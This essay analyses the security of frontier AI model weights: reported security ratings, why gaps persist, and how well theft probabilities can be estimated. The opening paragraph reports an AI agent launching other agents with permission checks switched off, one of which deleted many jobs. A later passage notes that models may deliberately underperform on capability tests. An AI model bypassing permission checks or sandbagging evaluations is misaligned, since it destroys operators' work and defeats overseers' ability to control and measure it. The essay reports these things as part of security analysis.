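A developer can also leave a gap through oversight, even when it has the knowledge and money to close it. ai.rud.is describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent a task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revised, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the problem only because of the deletions. Nobody reported a theft of weights. Anthropic now has controls that it thinks would very probably have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

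### The ratings reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, repeats the rating, which Reuters said it could not verify. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from earlier in 2026, also put the leading companies at roughly SL3.

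Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, according to Faisal. This is a fair objection to the exact rating, because outsiders may miss a strong internal control or a serious weakness, so access could move the rating in either direction.

The objection makes little difference to the main conclusion about Anthropic, because the company says its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or the best state attackers. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a rating just below SL3 is roughly what we would expect from Anthropic's own account. The evidence about OpenAI is thinner, consisting mainly of the unnamed sources, the earlier commentary and Anthropic's general remark about the industry.

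Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were not fully at SL3 and were well below what they would need to defend against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security does not match the dangers they describe. She thinks they could do much more and that the government should require it.

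### Why the gap exists

Developers may lack some protection because it is unavailable. This is a good explanation for the absence of SL5, at least in 2024, when RAND thought nobody could achieve it. It does not explain well why a company would fall just short of SL3, because stopping criminals and ordinary insiders does not require new kinds of hardware. It is less certain whether it explains the gap between SL3 and SL4. Neuberger and the former Anthropic employee both think companies could do more, but neither says what it would cost or when it could be done.

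Companies may also have decided that stronger protection would require too much sacrifice. Anthropic writes that its safety goals can require sacrifices and conflict with immediate commercial priorities. That decision could be reasonable if much of the sacrifice came from delays to useful work, or if the breach probability p were low.

Neuberger's criticism fits a different explanation, that companies give too little weight to losses that would fall on others. The developer in the example would itself lose only $10 billion from a theft, so it would refuse B at any p. At p = 20%, that refusal would cost society $7 billion a year. Even if the company's managers believe in the danger, investors, customers and competitors might push them towards the cheaper choice.

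Anthropic argued in 2025 that some thefts would add little to the danger. A company that believed this would leave the security gap open even if protection were available and it cared about everyone's losses. The argument is hard to reconcile with a warning that theft by a state would be a catastrophe, so critics can fairly ask a company that makes both claims which thefts it means.

Inverse cost-benefit analysis would be misleading here if the company could not have bought more protection. Observing how the company responds when its circumstances change would be better. The table shows what we would expect if a single explanation were correct.

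| Change | Protection is unavailable | Protection costs society more than it saves | The company discounts losses to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government pays the full cost | No upgrade | Upgrade | Upgrade |
| The company has to pay for all the harm from a theft | No upgrade | No upgrade | Upgrade |

Bankruptcy would limit the effect of liability, and a government is unlikely to run these experiments just to learn why companies behave as they do. But smaller pieces of evidence are obtainable. For example, a developer could publish a plan for SL4 with prices and dates, and independent engineers could judge whether more money would bring the dates forward. If more money would do so, the protection is not simply unavailable.

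An auditor could also check whether the company has already adopted the cheap measures, such as removing access from employees who don't need it. A company that has adopted all of these and has a credible plan for the remaining measures may well be struggling with a hard technical problem, but RAND's judgement about SL5 doesn't excuse leaving many of the cheap ones undone.

Internal records would help distinguish the other two explanations. If managers rejected an upgrade after comparing its cost only with the company's own possible losses, they discounted the losses to others. If they counted everyone's losses and still rejected it, they may have been right. An outsider would have to know whether p is above or below 11.25% to judge that in the running example.

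## Whether breach probabilities can be estimated well enough to help

In the running example, learning p exactly was worth $3 billion a year because it could change the choice between Package A and Package B. But nobody can learn p exactly, so people who think estimating p is largely a waste of effort can accept the $3 billion figure and still doubt that a real study would provide much of that value.

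A study can be worth something without being very reliable. Suppose it reports only whether p is above or below 11.25%, the point at which B becomes better than A, and the developer gives p the same weights as before (0.4 for 2%, 0.4 for 10% and 0.2 for 30%). The table shows what the study would be worth, counting everyone's losses.

| How often the study is right | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Always | $3.0 billion |
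| 80% of the time | $1.7 billion |
| 60% of the time | $0.5 billion |
| 50% of the time | Nothing |

The study also has to finish before its findings go out of date. If attackers and defences change so quickly that the findings hold for only a year after the research begins, a six-month study leaves six months to use them. The study that is right 80% of the time would then be worth about $0.9 billion, which is still far more than a team of experts would cost. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone can judge p much more accurately than a coin toss could.

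### The record of known thefts

Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are almost no known thefts of model weights to count. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, and the main disclosures of 2026 concerned distillation and weak defences, not confirmed theft.

Weights have leaked in other ways. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so we can learn little from these leaks about a developer that keeps every copy in-house.

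Thefts of other AI secrets suggest that a breach can stay hidden for a long time. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public. In March 2024, US prosecutors accused a Google engineer of copying more than 500 confidential files about AI chips and data centres over about a year.

Suppose the record covers 20 developer-years, such as five developers over four years, and contains no thefts. If p were 14% a year, the chance of seeing no thefts would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. This makes 14% the 95% upper bound on p, because any higher value would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. If people discover only half of all thefts, the yearly chance of a discovered theft is p/2, and the upper bound on p doubles to about 28%.

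Both bounds are above 11.25%, so the clean record can't rule out that B is the better package. Bringing the bound below 11.25% would take 26 developer-years without a theft if every theft was discovered, and 52 if only half were.

The record can still change how likely each value of p seems. A clean record is much less likely if p is 30% than if it is 2%, so the developer should give less weight to 30% and more to 2%. The size of that shift depends on what share of thefts are discovered.

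| Share of thefts discovered | New weight on 2% | New weight on 10% | New weight on 30% | Value of learning p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.0005 | $8 million a year |
| Half | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.016 | $0.2 billion a year |
| One in ten | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.13 | $2.0 billion a year |

If every theft became known, the developer would buy A after 20 years without one, and further research on p would be worth very little. If only one theft in ten became known, the developer would learn almost nothing from 20 years without a known theft.

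The right row depends on who the thief is. A criminal who steals a model to sell or ransom it usually has to reveal the theft. A government that wants the model for its own use has a strong reason to hide the theft, and advanced attackers often go unnoticed for years. The clean record is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals don't steal models often, but poor evidence about states, the attackers Package B is meant to stop.

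The calculation also treats all 20 developer-years as alike. Models are more valuable now than they were a few years ago, and Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as developers close off easier ways to copy a model's abilities. If only the latest five developer-years resemble the year ahead, the upper bound is 45%, even if every theft has come to light.

### Building an estimate from its parts

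Rasmussen's team had no record of reactor disasters, so they estimated the parts of an accident and combined them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose something similar for harm from AI. They work mainly at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
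2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who get no real help from AI.
4. Choose a measurable sign of what an AI model can do, such as its score on a test of hacking skills.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
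6. Combine the answers in a computer simulation.

The experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons and answer again. For each of the four quantities, they give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. The simulation repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from these ranges and multiplies the four together, which produces a spread of possible yearly losses rather than a single figure.

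Murray and colleagues tested one of their expert reviewers by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they asked him to check. He objected to all three. This is mildly encouraging, though a reviewer who can spot a planted error might still miss a mistake that he and the researchers both make.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same month, applies the method to cyberattacks. It models nine scenarios, from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a leading state that spies on a weapons manufacturer. None is the theft of model weights. The researchers assume that attackers already have full use of an AI model and ask how much more damage they can do with it, which is more relevant to the harm from a theft, H, than to p. The espionage scenario is closest to weight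 theft, since the spies steal designs for missiles and aircraft. Someone could adapt it by making an AI developer the target.

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted made estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to answer as five invented experts. A human expert then checked its answers for implausible figures.

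In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of the time raised the expected yearly loss. The expected loss fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large businesses. The researchers suspect that their method partly caused these two decreases. The language model often gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average.

The human experts and the language model both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The model's estimates of the chance that a step in the attack would succeed were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the simulation multiplied the estimates together, the increase in total loss due to AI could be more than ten times larger with the human estimates than with the model's. The average of the simulated values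 based on human estimates was higher than at least three quarters of those values, because a minority of very large losses accounted for much of it.

Some experts were also poor judges of their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should give a wide range. The researchers scored how consistently each expert did this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement between the guess's distance from the others and the width of the range. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38.

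The disagreement about the number of attacks would matter a great deal for weight theft. Suppose everyone at a developer agrees that a serious attempt has a 2% chance of success. Someone who expects one attempt a year would put p at 2% and choose A, while someone who expects ten would put it at about 18% and choose B. Better knowledge of the company's own defences would not settle this, because they disagree about how many attempts to expect.

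Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at this stage, though they think the results can help people compare risks and set priorities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission came to much the same view of Rasmussen's figures in 1979.

### How quickly the estimates go out of date

The method is slow because a single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the danger in question, and there are few of them. Tests of any one AI model also soon become obsolete. Murray and colleagues therefore tie their estimates to scores on standard tests, so that nobody has to question the experts again each time a developer releases a new model.

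This works only while models still score differently on the tests. The best results available to the researchers in October 2025 were 55% on one test and 12.5% on the other. The researchers also considered what would happen if a model could solve every task, so the estimates allow for some progress, but they don't cover models whose abilities go well beyond the tests. The estimates also leave out new defences, on the assumption that attackers adopt AI faster than defenders do.

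An estimate of p for weight theft would also become outdated if the study found an easy way into the developer's systems, because the developer would close it, lowering p. Much of the benefit of a study may therefore come from the weaknesses it uncovers, whether or not anyone trusts the final percentage.

Forecasts of how much a new ability changes a risk can at least be quick to use. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2025) asked experts about malicious programs that spread by themselves. If AI with the relevant ability was widely available, the experts' median estimate of the chance that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold. The sample was small and the underlying evidence fragmentary. But if a developer had put p at 4%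 and then learned that attackers' new tools had tripled it, p would now be 12% and B would be slightly better than A.

### Estimating the parts or the whole

Some people doubt that breaking a risk into parts improves the estimate. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's own summary of the two papers, a critic argued that it would be better to describe an AI model to the experts and ask them directly how much damage they expect. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, and heavy losses lead victims to improve their defences. An expert estimating the total damage can allow for both effects, but a model that multiplies fixed quantities can't.

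The critic also thought the method could hide disagreement. If experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the parts. The researchers chose one way to combine them, so the result looks more certain than the experts are.

SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad question may be imagining quite different attacks. They cited older research in which breaking a question into parts led to better estimates, but said it might not apply to their kind of model. They admitted they had not compared the two approaches and hoped to use both in future.

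Using both the detailed model and a direct question to the experts seems sensible for a developer, since the question takes little time. Suppose the model puts p at 4% and the same experts, asked directly, say 15%. The two estimates favour different packages, so the developer should find out what the experts have in mind that the model leaves out, such as an attacker who tries again after failing.

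### The forecasting tournament

The evidence is much better on how finely people can judge the chances of political events. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 forecasters answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

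Friedman and colleagues tested whether the exact percentages contained useful information. They scored each forecast by its squared error, so a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Then they rounded the forecasts into broad categories and scored them again. With three categories, they treated every forecast above 67% as 83%, the middle of the top category. If the exact figures had been meaningless, rounding them would not have worsened the scores.

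The table shows how much the average error grew. The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year.

| Forecasters | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 40% | 236% | 562% |

Rounding to "likely" or "unlikely" lost a lot of information, even for the weakest group. Seven categories were nearly as good as exact percentages for most people, though even the 0.5% loss among untrained people was too consistent to be due to chance. The superforecasters lost far more. Their percentage losses look so large partly because their original errors were so small, but they really could make finer distinctions.

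An hour of training helped people make finer distinctions, and so did working in a team. Education, numerical skill and thinking style made little difference once the researchers accounted for people's accuracy. A developer might therefore get useful percentages from its own security staff if it trained them and gave them enough practice. Practice may also help explain why these results look better than those of the national security officials who did worse with percentages than with phrases. The officials answered 35 questions in a single survey, while many of the tournament's forecasters made and revised predictions over months or years.

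The results are weakest at low probabilities, where the developer most needs them. With seven equal categories, the lowest runs from 0% to 14%, which includes both the 1% at which A becomes worthwhile and the 11.25% at which B becomes better than A. For ordinary forecasters, rounding estimates in that category to its midpoint of 7% increased the average error by 3.4% but slightly improved the result on the typical question. Under a different scoring rule, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both the average and the typical result. The superforecasters' low estimates did contain useful detail, since rounding them raised the average error by 86%. A very good forecaster may therefore be able to tell 3% from 12%, but we shouldn't assume that an ordinary one can.

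Weight theft is also harder to forecast than most of the tournament's questions, because forecasters may never find out whether they were right. The tournament's forecasters predicted an average of 76 days ahead, and the outcomes then became known, so they could learn from their mistakes and the organisers could identify the best forecasters.

Checking such forecasts against real thefts would take too long. Suppose one adviser says that p is 5% and another says 10%. Even if researchers learned of every theft, they would need about 150 developer-years of data to have a good chance of telling who was right. With ten developers, that would take 15 years, and by then both the models and the attackers would have changed a great deal.

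The developer can test its advisers on related questions whose answers it can check. Before it hires a team to attack its systems, it can ask each adviser how likely the team is to get past each control, then score the answers against the results. Murray and colleagues suggest testing their own method in a similar way, by publishing predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers. The developer probably shouldn't trust an adviser's estimate of p if the adviser does badly on these questions. Good scores justify some trust, but the adviser could still be wrong about what a foreign government intends to do.

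### When the reasoning itself is wrong

All these estimates assume that the reasoning behind them is roughly right. In "Probing the Improbable" (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg asked what follows if that reasoning is wrong. They focused on arguments that a disaster is extremely unlikely, such as the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Such an argument may put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but experts make mistakes in far more than one in a billion arguments.

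An estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in the theory, the model or the calculation. For example, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of about six megatons, but it reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the reaction.

Suppose an AI developer moves its weights to an isolated network, and its engineers calculate that a theft now has a one-in-100,000 chance each year. The developer thinks there is a 95% chance that their analysis is sound. If it isn't, perhaps because the engineers have overlooked a supplier with remote access, the developer would put p at 10%. The overall probability is

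0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.5%

That is about 500 times the engineers' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that they are wrong. Even if they spent years showing that the chance is one in a million instead of one in 100,000, the total would still be about 0.5%. The developer would learn more from a second team that tried to find a flaw in the first team's reasoning.

The difference can change the decision. If H is $20 trillion, an upgrade with the same cost and effect as moving from A to B is worthwhile when p is above about 0.11%. The engineers' figure is far below that, but 0.5% is well above it.

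The same doubt matters much less when the estimate is high. If the analysis gives 10%, and the developer would put p at 30% if the analysis were unsound, the overall figure is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 30%, or 11%. In the running example p is at least 2%, so this doubt is a bigger problem for the advisers' 1% estimate of the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe, and for still smaller figures such as the chance of human extinction.

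A developer can't remove the problem by adding detail to its risk model, because a single mistake may affect every part of it. Murray and colleagues note that their estimates depend on tests of what an AI model can do, but the testers may not have tried hard enough, or the AI model may have deliberately performed badly. Either would make every scenario look safer than it is. The researchers expect this uncertainty to outweigh all the others in a fuller risk model.

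Doubt about the reasoning doesn't always favour more protection, because the engineers may have overestimated the danger. But a very small estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high. An estimate of one in 100,000 can be too high by at most one in 100,000, while the true probability could be 10% or more.

### How much precision the decision needs

If H is $200 billion, the developer only needs to know whether p is below 1%, between 1% and 11.25%, or higher. The estimate has to fall entirely within one of these ranges, which a wide estimate can do and a narrow one near 1% or 11.25% may not.

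| Estimate of p | Width | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | 8 points | A |
| 15% to 40% | 25 points | B |
| 10% to 13% | 3 points | Unclear |

In the last case, more research would hardly be worthwhile. B's advantage over A is $(80p − 9) billion a year, so choosing B by mistake costs $1 billion if p is 10%, and choosing A by mistake costs $1.4 billion if p is 13%. But choosing A when p is 30% costs $15 billion. The estimate therefore only has to be good enough to prevent a large mistake, which is much easier than making it precise.

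Some evidence can show that p is high more easily than that it is low. Suppose a hired team reaches the weights in half of its attempts. A state should do at least as well, so p is above 11.25% as long as a serious attempt occurs in about one year out of four. If the team fails every time, the developer learns much less about what a state could do. A record with no thefts has the same weakness.

The example has so far treated H as known. B is better than A whenever p × H, the expected loss with present defences, is above $22.5 billion a year. Suppose the developer's estimate of p could be too high or too low by a factor of three, and its estimate of H by a factor of ten. If the two errors are unrelated, the expected loss is uncertain by a factor of about 13, and learning p exactly would reduce that only to ten.

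A developer in that position has little use for a better estimate of p until it knows more about H. If H is above $1.125 trillion, the developer would choose B without any further work on p. If H is well below that, a better estimate of p would be useful, and the developer would first need to find out roughly how many capable attackers are trying.
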